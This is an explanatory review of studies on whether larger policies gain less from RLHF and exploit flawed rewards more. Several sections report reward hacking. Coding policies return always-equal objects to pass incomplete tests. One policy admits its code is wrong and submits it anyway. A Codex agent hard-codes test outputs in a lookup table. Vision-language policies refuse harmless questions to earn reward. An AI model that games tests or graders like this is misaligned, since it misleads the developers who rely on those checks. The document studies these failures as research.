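Replacing the 9B reward model with the 32B one added 0.9 to 1.9 points. With PPO, the 32B reward model with 4 responses did better than the 9B one with 16. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, however, all four PPO runs in the table ended slightly below the policy's score of 71.4 before training. On AlignBench, the 9B reward model did clearly better than the 32B one. Hou and colleagues suggest this may be because the larger model overfits noise in the preference data.

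Hou and colleagues also used the reward models for best-of-n, where the 32B model's advantage was much greater than in PPO training. More generally, best-of-n improved results on the reasoning benchmarks considerably more than PPO did, so the reward models could be used to select better answers than PPO trained the policy to give. The paper names inaccurate reward models as a likely reason why RLHF scales poorly, but this comparison suggests that PPO did not make full use of the reward models it had.

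PPO and GRPO led to similar scores, although GRPO moved the policy further from its starting point and lengthened its answers more.

The reward models themselves improved more readily with data. For mathematics, Hou and colleagues varied the number of questions, up to 11,000, and the number of solutions per question, up to 40. They had each reward model choose among answers from GLM4-9B-chat. For a dataset of a given size, more questions worked better than more solutions per question. Aouad and colleagues had left this open because they increased prompts and comparisons together.

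Hou and colleagues also labelled the steps of mathematical solutions by checking how often the model reached the right answer when it continued from each step. Reward models trained on these labels chose better answers on MATH but had no consistent advantage on GPQA or LiveCodeBench, for which the training data contained no such labels. For all their policy runs, they therefore used reward models trained only on final answers.

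### A case where larger policies did not always gain less

Few other experiments vary policy size while holding one learned reward model fixed, and some of those were designed to answer another question. In *Parameter Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Sidahmed, Phatale and colleagues (2024) tested whether RLHF works when developers train only a small set of added parameters. They trained three sizes of Google's PaLM 2 model, using one fixed reward model for each dataset, and reported scores before and after RL for four tasks. A larger PaLM 2 model judged the results.

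The table shows the results of training all of the policy's parameters. For harmlessness, the score is the percentage of responses judged harmless. For summaries, it is the percentage that beat summaries from a fixed opponent, an instruction-tuned version of the largest of the three models. For phone control, it is the percentage of actions judged correct.

| Task | Smallest policy | Middle policy | Largest policy |
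|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 66.7 → 96.6 (+29.9) | 70.3 → 96.1 (+25.8) | 75.5 → 96.6 (+21.1) |
| Summaries of Reddit posts | 16.0 → 48.4 (+32.4) | 33.6 → 77.7 (+44.1) | 50.0 → 87.0 (+37.0) |
| Summaries of chat messages | 14.1 → 33.7 (+19.6) | 48.1 → 64.3 (+16.2) | 50.0 → 73.2 (+23.2) |
| Phone control | 24.3 → 11.7 (−12.6) | 48.5 → 52.4 (+3.9) | 77.7 → 81.6 (+3.9) |

Only the harmlessness results match the finding by Gao and colleagues and by Hou and colleagues that larger policies gain less from RLHF. All three policies finished at about 96%, so the smallest, which started lowest, gained the most. But most of the larger policies' apparent disadvantage disappears when the gain is measured as the share of harmful responses that RL removed, which was 90% for the smallest policy, 87% for the middle one and 86% for the largest.

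On Reddit summaries the middle policy gained the most percentage points in win rate, and on chat messages the largest did. But equal gains in percentage points don't reflect equal improvements, because moving from 85% to 95% takes a larger improvement than moving from 50% to 60%. Changes in the odds of winning reflect changes in reward more closely, because in the Bradley-Terry model a difference in reward equals the logarithm of the odds. On Reddit summaries, RL multiplied the odds by 4.9 for the smallest policy, 6.9 for the middle one and 6.7 for the largest. On chat messages the factors were 3.1, 1.9 and 2.7, so by this measure the smallest policy gained the most there.

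In the phone-control results, RL made the smallest policy worse. The middle policy gained 3.9 points when Sidahmed and colleagues trained all its parameters and 20.9 when they trained only the added ones. This 17-point difference between training methods at one policy size makes it hard to attribute small differences between sizes to size.

The experiments did not track gold reward against KL, and the judge was a language model whose judgements of summaries agreed with people's 77% of the time in a check of 50 examples. Still, the results are enough to reject the claim that larger policies always gain less from a fixed reward model. In two of the four tasks, the largest policy gained more points than the smallest even though it started from a much higher score, and in a third task it improved while the smallest got worse.

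### Best-of-n with small open models

Qin, Feng and Yang (2024), in *Towards Understanding the Influence of Reward Margin on Preference Model Performance*, reached a conclusion closer to that of Gao and colleagues. They applied best-of-n to two policies, one with about 1.4 billion parameters and one with 6.9 billion, using four reward models with 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters. They took up to 256 samples, which corresponds to a KL divergence of about 4.5 nats, and used GPT-4 and a larger reward model to compare the chosen answers with a baseline.

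With the smaller policy, win rates rose with n at first and then levelled off or fell slightly. The best n was 64 for the 410M reward model and 8 for the 2.8B one. With the larger policy, win rates generally rose with n, but less smoothly. Qin and colleagues inferred from this that a policy benefits less when it is much larger than its reward model.

The experiment is consistent with the idea that policy size affects best-of-n, but it is weak evidence that larger policies benefit less. The 410M reward model was the smallest relative to the 6.9B policy, with about a seventeenth of its parameters, so the benefit should have been weakest there. Instead, it was the only reward model with a pronounced upward trend. An irregular curve also does not necessarily mean a small gain.

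### Newer experiments report final quality more often than gains

Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) ran the closest recent counterpart to Gao and colleagues' experiment in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*. They trained Qwen3 policies of 0.6B to 8B parameters to write short stories, using a fixed 4B reward model. This generative reward model reads two stories and writes a verdict on which is better, instead of scoring each one. The policy wrote two stories per prompt, and an online form of DPO made the winning story more probable relative to the losing one. The gold judge was a 32B model trained on readers' votes on Reddit.

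One version of the 4B reward model answered immediately, and another reasoned first. With the immediate version, larger policies reached higher gold Elo ratings, peaking at 1,013 for the 0.6B policy, 1,488 for the 4B policy and 1,736 for the 8B policy. A 400-point lead on the Elo scale means odds of ten to one, so by the gold judge's standard, the best 8B policy would beat the best 4B policy about 81% of the time.

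Raychev and colleagues reported the quality each policy reached but not how much it improved on its starting rating. The 8B policy may have been well ahead before training began, so their results are compatible with larger policies gaining more, less or the same. High gold ratings also did not always mean varied writing. In one 4B run with the immediate version, 94% of the stories from the highest-rated stage opened with the same line.

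With the reasoning version, the 8B policy again had the highest peak, but it peaked at about step 130 and then declined. The 4B policy peaked at about step 320, and the two smaller policies peaked near the end of the roughly 460 recorded steps. This doesn't necessarily contradict Gao and colleagues, whose policies peaked at almost the same KL, because policies can move different KL distances in the same number of steps. The surviving KL records are too heavily processed to show whether the 8B policy peaked at a smaller KL or reached a similar KL in fewer steps. Each curve also comes from a single run.

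Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) found a different ordering in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained 7B, 14B and 32B Qwen2.5 policies to answer medical questions. GPT-4o-mini checked each answer against a list of criteria to produce the training reward, and judgements from three stronger models provided the reference reward. The three policies ended with similar training reward, but the larger ones reached higher reference reward. Reference reward peaked at step 250 for the 7B policy, step 200 for the 14B and step 400, the last checkpoint, for the 32B.

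The largest policy peaked last here but first in the story-writing runs with the reasoning version. The algorithms, tasks and reward signals all differed. GPT-4o-mini also worked from instructions rather than from training on preference comparisons, so the experiment only indirectly tests a learned reward model. Mahmoud and colleagues mainly studied how often the grader wrongly gave credit, and did not analyse each policy's improvement over its starting score.

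Many other papers include several policy sizes but also change something else. Gao and colleagues point out that an earlier study by Bai and colleagues enlarged the policy and the reward model together. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) also enlarges both, using Pythia and Qwen2.5 models of 1B to 3B parameters, and uses a different gold judge for the larger policies. In *Discriminative Policy Optimization for Token-Level Reward Models* (2025), PPO improved scores on school mathematics problems for both a 1B and a 7B policy, but the 1B policy was from Llama 3.2 and the 7B policy was from the older Llama 2. Any difference in their gains could come from pretraining as easily as from size.

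## Whether larger policies exploit the reward more

A larger policy can gain less from a reward model without exploiting it more, since it may have fewer poor answers to improve. Evidence of exploitation has to involve the reward model's mistakes. For example, the larger policy might have higher proxy reward but lower true quality, a wider gap between its proxy and gold rewards, or a larger share of responses that are rewarded more than they deserve. These measures can rank the same two policies differently.

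Gao and colleagues measured exploitation by the gap between proxy and gold reward, which was almost the same for their 1.2B and 6B policies. Later work has relied on this result; *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025), for example, cites it to justify its choice of policy. But two policy sizes are weak evidence, and experiments with other kinds of reward have had mixed results, with larger policies exploiting the reward more, less or about as much as smaller ones.

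### Larger networks in four simulators

The best-known evidence that larger policies exploit the reward more comes from small neural networks, not language models. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) wrote nine flawed rewards by hand for the Atari game Riverraid and for simulators of road traffic, COVID restrictions and insulin dosing. They trained policies on these rewards, then scored the policies with the reward they cared about. They varied the width and depth of the networks, which changed the number of parameters by a factor of between 100 and 10,000, depending on the simulator.

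| Simulator | Flaw in the reward | Did larger networks get lower true reward? |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalty on acceleration too small | No |
| Traffic | Penalty on lane changes too small | Yes, abruptly |
| Traffic | Average speed in place of commute time | Yes, abruptly |
| Traffic | Speed measured only near the merge | Yes, abruptly |
| COVID | Too little weight on health | No |
| COVID | Political cost left out | Yes, abruptly |
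| Riverraid | Too little weight on smooth movement | No |
| Riverraid | Penalty for shooting added | No |
| Insulin | Health risk in place of cost | Yes, gradually |

True reward fell as policies got larger in five of the nine cases. In four of them it dropped suddenly at a certain size, which Pan and colleagues call a phase transition.

In the clearest case, a policy controls a car merging onto a highway from a ramp, and simulated human drivers control the other cars. The designers want short commutes, but the flawed reward measures average speed. Smaller networks let the car merge, which slows the highway traffic a little. Larger networks keep the car stopped on the ramp. Suppose that 20 cars are travelling at 30 metres per second and that a merging car would slow the traffic until all 21 were moving at 27. Stopping the car gives an average speed of 28.6, so it earns a higher reward than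 merging, even though the stopped car never finishes its commute.

Larger networks also failed in less perverse ways. In the insulin simulator, they were better at preventing dangerously low blood sugar, which they were rewarded for, but they used more insulin. Pan and colleagues took the true reward to be the cost to a patient who needs the cheapest treatment. At their prices of $1,350 for an emergency visit and $0.32 for a unit of insulin, about 4,200 extra units cancel the saving from one avoided visit, and the larger network's treatment cost more overall. In the COVID simulator, larger networks imposed restrictions earlier. This kept both hospital use and average restrictions low, but it did not account for the political damage of acting before the public could see a problem. These failures resemble those in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theory, in which a capable optimiser sacrifices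 whatever the reward leaves out.

Increasing policy size did not lower the true reward when the flawed reward required the same skill. In Riverraid with a shooting penalty, the flawed reward favoured staying alive while shooting little, and the true reward was the game score. Larger networks scored higher because they steered better, survived longer and passed more checkpoints. But a positive correlation between the two rewards did not guarantee this. In most of the cases Pan and colleagues checked, the rewards were positively correlated even where optimisation lowered the true reward.

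All these networks were trained from scratch, and some were tiny. For the merging case, Pan and colleagues chose a network with one hidden layer of four units as their example of a trustworthy policy. A network that small may behave well only because it can't represent the exploit. Even the smallest pretrained language model in the other experiments has far more capacity.

### Coding policies that cheat on their tests

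Exploitation also increased with size in one experiment on pretrained language models. In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) trained models to solve programming-contest problems. The reward was the share of tests passed, but the test program was incomplete and had three known loopholes. One loophole was that a solution could return an object that compares as equal to anything. A complete set of tests provided the gold reward. Beigi and colleagues counted a solution as a hack if it scored at least 0.8 on the flawed tests and below 0.1 on the complete ones.

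In the main run, which used a 14B Qwen2.5-Coder policy, the score on the flawed tests rose to 0.86, while the score on the complete tests peaked at 0.49 around step 100 and then fell to 0.12. By the end of training, hacks made up 8% of solutions for a 1.5B policy, 48% for a 7B policy and 65% for the 14B one. The paper lists a 32B policy among those trained but reports no hack rate for it.

Some of the 17-point increase from 7B to 14B may come from instruction tuning. The 7B result appears to come from a base model, because its other reported measurement matches the base model's, while the 14B policy had already been instruction-tuned. Beigi and colleagues also trained instruction-tuned models of 7 to 8 billion parameters from three families. Llama 3 had the lowest hack rate of these, at 48%, so the instruction-tuned Qwen 7B model must have hacked more often than that.

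The contrast between 1.5B and 7B is much larger, plausibly because a 1.5B model rarely writes working code that defeats a test program. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that the policy already produces now and then. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) describes a run in which a policy generated a particular exploit only 5 times in 76,800 responses and never learned to use it.

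Beigi and colleagues' measurements are consistent with this. They showed each model a fixed set of cheating solutions and asked whether each one was correct, whether a limited test program would accept it, and how it might fool the tests. The 1.5B model gave clear and specific answers to all three questions for 10% of the solutions, compared with 62% for the 7B model and 78% for the 14B model.

The 14B policy also stated more often that its cheating solutions were wrong, from 11% of cases at training step 40 to 74% at step 200. In one example, it wrote that its code did not solve the problem but would pass the tests, and submitted it anyway. This behaviour comes close to adversarial Goodhart, which Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak to show.

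Differences between model families can be as large as those between sizes. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), three Qwen models of 7 to 8 billion parameters went through the same training and then hacked a separate coding test at rates of 17%, 38% and 41%. Beigi and colleagues found much smaller differences, with hack rates of 45% to 50% for base models from three families. They compared sizes within one family, which at least keeps differences between families from affecting the result.

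### Undeserved credit from a weak grader

In the medical experiment by Mahmoud and colleagues, where GPT-4o-mini graded answers against a checklist, exploitation grew at about the same rate for the 7B, 14B and 32B policies. Every 25 training steps, the researchers checked which criteria GPT-4o-mini had newly credited since the previous checkpoint. They counted a new credit as wrong if all three stronger reference judges rejected it.

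For all three policies, about 39% of new credits were wrong at the first measurement, and this share rose by about 25 percentage points during training, reaching 65% for the 7B policy. The larger policies still had a smaller overall gap between training and reference reward because their reference scores were higher.

The two findings are compatible because the error rate covers only new credits, while the gap covers every criterion. A larger policy may properly satisfy more of the checklist from the start. It would then have fewer undeserved credits in total, even if it picks up new ones as readily as a small policy.

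The error rate, meaning the share of new credits that are wrong, could also rise without any new kind of exploitation. A criterion counts as newly credited whenever the previous checkpoint didn't get credit for it, even if an earlier one did. Borderline criteria can therefore gain and lose credit repeatedly and be counted several times. They probably make up more of the new credits once a policy has stopped improving.

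Mahmoud and colleagues also trained the 7B policy with a stronger grader, GPT-OSS-120B, and the share of new credits that were wrong no longer rose. It stayed between 15% and 21% on medical questions and between 19% and 28% on science questions, where it had risen from 63% to 75% with GPT-4o-mini. At least for medical questions, the choice of grader mattered far more than making the policy over four times as large.

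Optimisation also increased the difference between the graders. On answers from the untrained policy, GPT-4o-mini wrongly credited about 10% of the medical criteria and 20% of the science criteria, against about 5% for the stronger grader in both subjects. During training, the runs with GPT-4o-mini accumulated about seven times as many wrong credits as the runs with the stronger grader. On HealthBench, an outside benchmark of medical answers, the score of the 7B policy trained with GPT-4o-mini peaked at step 200 and lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the 7B policy trained with the stronger grader kept almost all of its gain.

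The reference score also misses some faults, because it uses the same checklists. After training with the strong grader, judges who followed the checklist preferred the 7B policy's new medical answers on 85.8% of prompts. Judges of the same kind without a checklist preferred the original policy's answers on 78.4%. About 90% of the checklists' weight rewarded including something, and only about 9% rewarded avoiding errors or unwanted content. The trained policy's answers were more complete, but also longer, less relevant and less accurate.

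This comparison covered only the 7B policy. The higher reference scores of the 14B and 32B policies therefore show that they satisfied the checklists better, but their answers may not have been better overall. Each setting also had only one training run, and the larger policies trained for slightly fewer steps.

### Smaller policies that over-optimise sooner

Rafailov and colleagues found the opposite of Pan and colleagues' result when they trained Pythia models of 1B, 2.8B and 6.9B parameters to summarise Reddit posts. They used DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, all of which learn directly from preference comparisons. They tried seven values of β, which sets the strength of the KL constraint. GPT-4 judged the summaries against those in the dataset.

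Win rates rose and then fell as KL distance grew, much as they do in ordinary RLHF, and Gao and colleagues' RL equation fitted them well. With weak constraints, 6.9B policies peaked after only a quarter of the training data. At the same β, the 1B policy moved much further from its starting point than the larger policies and began to over-optimise almost immediately. The 6.9B policy was less prone to this, and with IPO its win rate fell little or not at all.

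Over-optimisation is possible with DPO, even without a reward model, because the comparisons constrain only the relative probabilities of the responses compared. Suppose an initial policy is equally likely to give responses A and B, and annotators who compare them are evenly split. DPO's loss then requires only that A and B stay equally likely. The policy can give each a probability of one half, or give each almost none and put nearly all its probability on a response C that nobody compared.

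The experiment is weak evidence about policy size, however, because the policy also plays the part of the reward model. Rearranging the formula for the optimal policy under a KL penalty gives

r(x, y) = β · log [π(y|x) / π_init(y|x)] + a term that depends only on the prompt

The extra term cancels in any comparison of two responses to the same prompt. Training a larger policy with DPO therefore also means fitting a larger reward model, and Gao and colleagues found that larger reward models withstand optimisation better. The 1B policy's implicit reward also tracked response length much more closely than the larger policies' did, and length is the kind of simple feature that a weak reward model might overvalue.

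In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) kept the reward separate from the policy and still found less exploitation at larger sizes. They trained Qwen3-VL models, which take images as well as text, to answer harmless questions about pictures and refuse risky ones. The hand-written reward depended only on the form of the output and strongly favoured refusal. They then used a much larger model to judge which responses were hacks, such as refusing a harmless question.

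| Policy size | Hacks with the form-only reward | Hacks with a reward that also checked the answer |
|---|---|---|
| 2B | 42.6% | 25.5% |
| 4B | 33.2% | 16.6% |
| 8B | 19.1% | 14.5% |
| 32B | 18.3% | 11.9% |

Both a larger policy and a better reward reduced hacking. The better reward matched keywords from a reference answer, so it still made mistakes that a policy could exploit.

In a stress test, Yao and colleagues gave 5 points for one exact refusal phrase and deducted 1 point for anything else. The effect of size depended on the training algorithm, so a result from one algorithm may not carry over to another. With GRPO, the 2B, 4B and 8B policies all produced hacks in 48% to 53% of responses. With RLOO, which compares each response's reward with the average reward of the others, the rate stayed at 67% to 68%. With DAPO, a variant of GRPO, it fell from 67% at 2B to 46% at 8B.

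### Stronger coding agents on hidden tests

In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) tested existing coding agents without training them further. In each of the 30 tasks, the agent writes a sizeable program, such as a file parser or an operating system kernel. The agent can see tests that check individual features, and it revises its code until they pass. Hidden tests then check whether the features work together, as the written specification requires. Zhao and colleagues call the difference between the two pass rates the reward hacking gap. The gap was smaller for models with higher MMLU scores.

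Nearly every model passed almost all the visible tests, so the gap was roughly 100% minus the score on the hidden tests. A smaller gap therefore mainly means that the agent wrote better software, and is weak evidence of how readily the agent would exploit a flaw. In one typical case, an agent built a database that handled each type of query correctly but failed when a query combined them. It passed all the visible tests and 35% of the hidden ones. Zhao and colleagues say this was not deliberate, and they found deliberate exploits to be rare.

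The most striking deliberate exploit came from Codex, one of the stronger agents. Asked to write a compiler, it stored the expected outputs of the visible tests in a 2,900-line table and looked them up, which passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, it had written a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones, but the search procedure kept the lookup table because it scored higher on the visible tests.

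Released models also differ in much more than size. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), exploits were common among models whose later training was mainly reinforcement learning, and almost absent among models that had also received broader training for safety and helpfulness. A correlation between capability and hacking across released models may therefore reflect differences in training.

### Why the results point in different directions

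The experiments differ in several ways at once, which makes it hard to identify the cause of the disagreement.

| Experiment | Starting point | Reward | Measure of exploitation | Effect of a larger or stronger model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | Pretrained | Learned score | Proxy-gold gap | About the same |
| Pan and colleagues | Untrained | Hand-written | True reward after training | More in 5 of 9 cases |
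| Beigi and colleagues | Pretrained | Flawed tests | Share of hacks | More |
| Mahmoud and colleagues | Pretrained | Model with a checklist | Share of new credits that are wrong | About the same |
| Rafailov and colleagues | Pretrained | No separate reward | Fall in win rate | Less |
| Yao and colleagues | Pretrained | Hand-written | Share of hacks | Less |
| Zhao and colleagues | Finished agents | Visible tests | Visible minus hidden score | Less |

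Pretraining could explain why Pan and colleagues' result differs from Gao and colleagues'. An untrained network needs enough capacity to learn an exploit, whereas a pretrained policy can already write at length or sound confident. But Beigi and colleagues' policies were pretrained, and the larger ones still hacked the reward more.

The kind of reward doesn't explain why the results differ either. The two experiments in which larger policies exploited the reward more both used explicit rules or tests, which tend to have sharp loopholes, whereas a learned score is more likely to have many small errors. But Yao and colleagues also used a hand-written reward, and their larger policies exploited it less.

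A better explanation may be how hard the exploit is compared with the honest task. Beating a test program takes programming skill that the 1.5B policy may have lacked, so hacking increased once policies were capable of it. Refusing to answer is easy at any size, while correctly judging whether a picture is harmless is harder, so Yao and colleagues' larger policies had less need of the shortcut. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) tested five models on puzzles with built-in loopholes, such as Wordle and the Tower of Hanoi, and most cheated more often as the puzzles became harder. This supports the second half of the explanation, because the same task is harder for a weaker model.

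If this is right, larger policies should not exploit an ordinary reward model much more than smaller ones do, as long as its main errors, such as a preference for long answers, are easy to exploit. The equal gaps that Gao and colleagues found fit this prediction. Larger policies would exploit the reward model more than smaller ones if the remaining errors took skill to find. None of these experiments systematically varied the difficulty of the exploit across policy sizes, so the explanation is still a conjecture.

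Unequal amounts of optimisation could account for some of the differences. Gao and colleagues compared policies at equal KL distance, Beigi and colleagues at equal training budgets, and Mahmoud and colleagues at nearly equal numbers of steps. If larger policies generally move less far per step, as Gao and colleagues' did under PPO, they look safer when compared at equal steps than at equal KL. This effect might explain part of the similarity that Mahmoud and colleagues found, but it makes Beigi and colleagues' increase harder to explain. In Rafailov and colleagues' experiment, the 1B policy probably declined early partly because it had moved further at the same β.

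The timing of hacking also varies widely by chance. Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026), in *SimHack*, recorded 325 training runs of Qwen3 policies with 0.6B and 4B parameters on coding problems with loopholes. They noted the step at which at least half of a policy's responses were hacks. When they split ten runs of the same 4B recipe into two groups of five, the groups' median steps differed by 24% on average. Policies that hacked more often before training did not always reach the 50% threshold sooner. Comparing single runs of different-sized policies at a fixed step could therefore easily rank the sizes wrongly.

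Some of the disagreement remains even within one experiment, because it depends on how exploitation is defined. With Yao and colleagues' form-only reward, the share of hacks fell by more than half between 2B and 32B. But the judge found 54.9% of the 32B policy's answers worse than those it gave before reinforcement learning. Average quality on the judge's ten-point scale also fell, by 0.98 points for the 2B policy and 0.64 for the 32B policy.

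## Why a larger policy may gain less

If larger policies exploited the reward model more, that would explain why they gain less true quality from RLHF, but experiments have given conflicting results on whether they exploit it more. Alternatively, a larger policy may have less left to improve, the reward model may score its answers less accurately, or its answers' scores may be too similar for it to learn quickly. RLHF may also only update what the policy already learned from demonstrations.

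If rewards are normally distributed, a policy's gain in gold reward is at most ρ·s·√(2K), where ρ is the correlation between proxy and gold reward, s is the spread of gold reward among the policy's responses to one prompt, and K measures how far training moves the policy from its starting point. A larger policy can therefore gain less because its responses differ less in quality, because the reward model ranks them less accurately, or because training moves it less.

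### Less room to improve

Gao and colleagues expected the larger policy to gain less because it starts with a higher gold reward. They were surprised that its gold reward did not peak much earlier than the smaller policy's.

Even for a single policy, a high starting score can make a gain look small. Hou and colleagues tested their 9B policy on four reasoning benchmarks before and after PPO with the 32B reward model and four responses per prompt.

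| Benchmark | Score before PPO | Gain (points) | Share of errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 85.3 | 1.2 | 8% |
| MATH | 48.2 | 5.3 | 10% |
| GPQA | 27.8 | 4.8 | 7% |
| LiveCodeBench | 21.0 | 3.3 | 4% |

The policy gained the fewest points on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, but its error rate fell by a larger proportion there than on GPQA or LiveCodeBench. The 8% reduction is a rough estimate because the GSM8K gain is only about as large as the test's sampling error.

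The same adjustment probably explains only part of the difference between policy sizes. The 9B policy removed 6.5% of its errors. To remove the same share, the 200B policy would have had to start at about 71%, which is unlikely. It is even less likely to have matched the 9B policy's 21% rise in the odds of a correct answer. The next table shows what the 200B policy's 1.9-point gain would mean at several possible starting scores.

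| Assumed starting score | Share of errors removed | Increase in the odds of a correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3.8% | 8% |
| 60% | 4.8% | 8% |
| 71% | 6.6% | 10% |
| 88% | 16% | 21% |

To match the 9B policy's increase in odds, the 200B policy would have had to start at about 88%.

Headroom could explain more of the difference if the larger policy's remaining errors are harder to fix. Reinforcement learning can strengthen a correct solution only if the policy sometimes produces one. Suppose a small policy reliably solves 30% of the questions and occasionally solves another 20%, while a large policy reliably solves 60% and occasionally solves another 8%. The large policy still gets about 40% of the questions wrong, but training could easily improve it only on the 8% it occasionally solves. Hou and colleagues tested their policies with greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable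 next token, so occasional successes would not have appeared in the starting scores. A developer could measure this kind of headroom by sampling many answers to each question before training.

The harmlessness experiment by Sidahmed and colleagues is the clearest example of limited headroom, because policies of all three sizes ended close to the maximum score.

Gold reward has no such maximum, and headroom alone doesn't fit the GPT-3 results well. Suppose the larger policy had less to gain but lost as much to the reward model's errors. In the best-of-n equation R = d(a − b·d), a would then fall and b would stay the same, so the peak at d = a/(2b) would come earlier. With the invented constants a = 0.6 and b = 0.12, a 30% cut in a moves the peak from 6.25 nats to 3.1 and halves the gain there. Gao and colleagues found almost the same peak distance for both policies. A full explanation therefore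 has to account for the larger policy losing less to over-optimisation as well as gaining less.

### Less accurate rewards for larger policies

Hou and colleagues suspect that inaccurate reward models add substantial noise to policy training. Lambert and Calandra (2023) write in *The Alignment Ceiling* that reward models usually peak at only 60% to 75% accuracy on held-out comparisons.

If a reward model were equally inaccurate for every policy, it would shrink all their gains in the same proportion. Its inaccuracy can therefore explain the effect of size only if it is worse at ranking the larger policy's responses. This is plausible because a small policy's answers may include obvious nonsense, which almost any reward model can spot, whereas two answers from a large policy may differ only in a subtle factual error.

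In *It Takes Two*, Lu, Shen and colleagues (2024) trained ten policies and ten reward models of varying quality from LLaMA 2 7B by changing the amount of training data, then ran RLHF with every pairing. Improving either the policy or the reward model improved the results up to a point, then stopped helping. All the policies had 7 billion parameters, so a policy can evidently gain less from RLHF just because it starts out better.

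To find the cause of this plateau, Lu and colleagues collected answers to 1,000 prompts from their best and fifth-best policies and asked people which answer was better. Their best reward model disagreed with people about 40% of the time, though the paper's abstract gives 35%. Some of this disagreement must come from inconsistency in the human labels. In the AlpacaFarm experiments, a single person's choice differed from the majority of three others 35% of the time, so even a perfect reward model might have disagreed with many of the labels.

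The reward model's errors limited what training achieved. When Lu and colleagues removed the prompts on which its judgements differed from people's, RLHF produced a significantly better policy. They also developed SEAM, an automatic measure of how likely a policy is to write poor responses that the reward model overrates. In one version of SEAM, GPT-4 wrote the poor responses. Removing the 20% of prompts that did worst on this version improved the results and made the plateau less pronounced, while removing 20% at random made no significant difference.

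Lu and colleagues then repeated the comparison with larger base models. The reward model agreed with people on 60.5% of pairs at 7B, 60.7% at 13B and 60.4% at 70B. Because they enlarged the policy and the reward model together, the results do not show what happens when a policy is larger than its reward model.

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, provide a closer test. They trained three pairs of policies, each with one policy of about 1 billion parameters and one of about 3 billion, against the same four public reward models, and used another reward model as the gold reward. The larger policy gained less gold reward in eleven of the twelve comparisons. But in eight of the twelve, the reward model ranked the larger policy's responses more accurately than the smaller one's. Growing reward-model error therefore can't explain most of the smaller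 gains. The reward models had between 2 and 8 billion parameters, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when the policy is many times larger than the reward model.

Hou and colleagues saw gains shrink even with a 200B reward model, which is also some evidence against the idea that the policy has to be larger than the reward model for this to happen.

The best evidence that reward error explains why larger policies may gain less comes from mathematical reasoning. Rewards are usually more reliable there because a program can check an answer against a known solution, which avoids most of the errors of a learned reward model. In *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, Tan, Geng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters on this task. Larger models consistently used both compute and data more efficiently, so large policies are not poor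 learners in general. But more efficient learning does not necessarily mean a larger total gain, and Tan and colleagues' experiment differs from Hou and colleagues' in much more than the reward.

### Responses that score too much alike

A reward model can rank every response correctly and still train a policy poorly if it gives them all nearly the same score. Razin and colleagues measure how much the scores differ with reward variance, the variance of proxy reward among a policy's responses to one prompt. It equals half the average squared difference in reward between two randomly drawn responses.

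They prove that low reward variance makes learning slow for policy gradient methods, the family that includes PPO and GRPO. The time needed to raise either the proxy or the gold reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to

(average reward variance under the initial policy)^(−1/3)

A thousandfold drop in variance therefore raises this minimum time tenfold. Earlier work had shown that the gradient is small when reward variance is low. Razin and colleagues show that the higher derivatives are small too, so the gradient cannot grow quickly once training starts.

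A policy with only two possible responses shows the mechanism. Suppose it starts by giving each a probability of one half, and the reward model scores the better one Δ points higher. If each response has its own adjustable parameter and training follows the exact gradient, the log-odds of the better response grow at the rate

2p(1 − p)·Δ

where p is its current probability. With Δ = 0.1, reaching any given p takes ten times as long as with Δ = 1, although the ranking is correct in both cases.

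Both runs eventually settle on the better response, so the theorem limits only how fast a policy improves. With a KL penalty, however, Δ also affects the final policy. The optimal odds in the example are exp(Δ/β), so with β = 0.5 the better response ends with a probability of 88% if Δ = 1, but only 55% if Δ = 0.1. A developer who keeps β fixed may therefore mistake weak separation for a limit on what the policy can learn, even though lowering β would remove the difference.

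In their main experiment, Razin and colleagues trained a 2.8B Pythia policy against five learned reward models and against an altered gold reward, which they multiplied by 0.001 on half the prompts. The altered reward was perfectly accurate because it kept every ranking, but training on it raised gold reward much more slowly than training on less accurate reward models with higher variance. For the first couple of epochs, training on one learned reward model even raised gold reward faster than training on the original gold reward. With longer training on a learned reward model, gold reward levelled off sooner and sometimes fell.

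Across reward models, reward variance predicted the gain in proxy reward after one epoch well, with correlations between 0.66 and 0.98. Its correlation with the gain in gold reward was 0.83 in the main experiment but only 0.26 to 0.41 in four variations with a 1B policy. High variance makes the policy learn faster, but what the policy learns also depends on the reward model's accuracy.

The next table shows Razin and colleagues' results for the two policy sizes, averaged over the four public reward models. They had fine-tuned two of the model pairs themselves, and Meta had instruction-tuned the Llama Instruct models.

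| Policies (smaller → larger) | Gain in gold reward | Gain in proxy reward | Reward variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 1B → 2.8B | 0.151 → 0.133 | 0.381 → 0.397 | 0.51 → 0.50 |
| Llama 3.2, 1B → 3B | 0.288 → 0.253 | 0.653 → 0.564 | 0.58 → 0.47 |
| Llama 3.2 Instruct, 1B → 3B | 0.107 → 0.095 | 0.245 → 0.222 | 0.30 → 0.29 |

In each pair, the larger policy gained 11% or 12% less gold reward. Low reward variance is a reasonable explanation for the Llama 3.2 pair, where variance fell by about a fifth and proxy reward also rose less. It doesn't explain the Pythia pair, where variance hardly changed and the larger policy gained more proxy reward but less gold reward.

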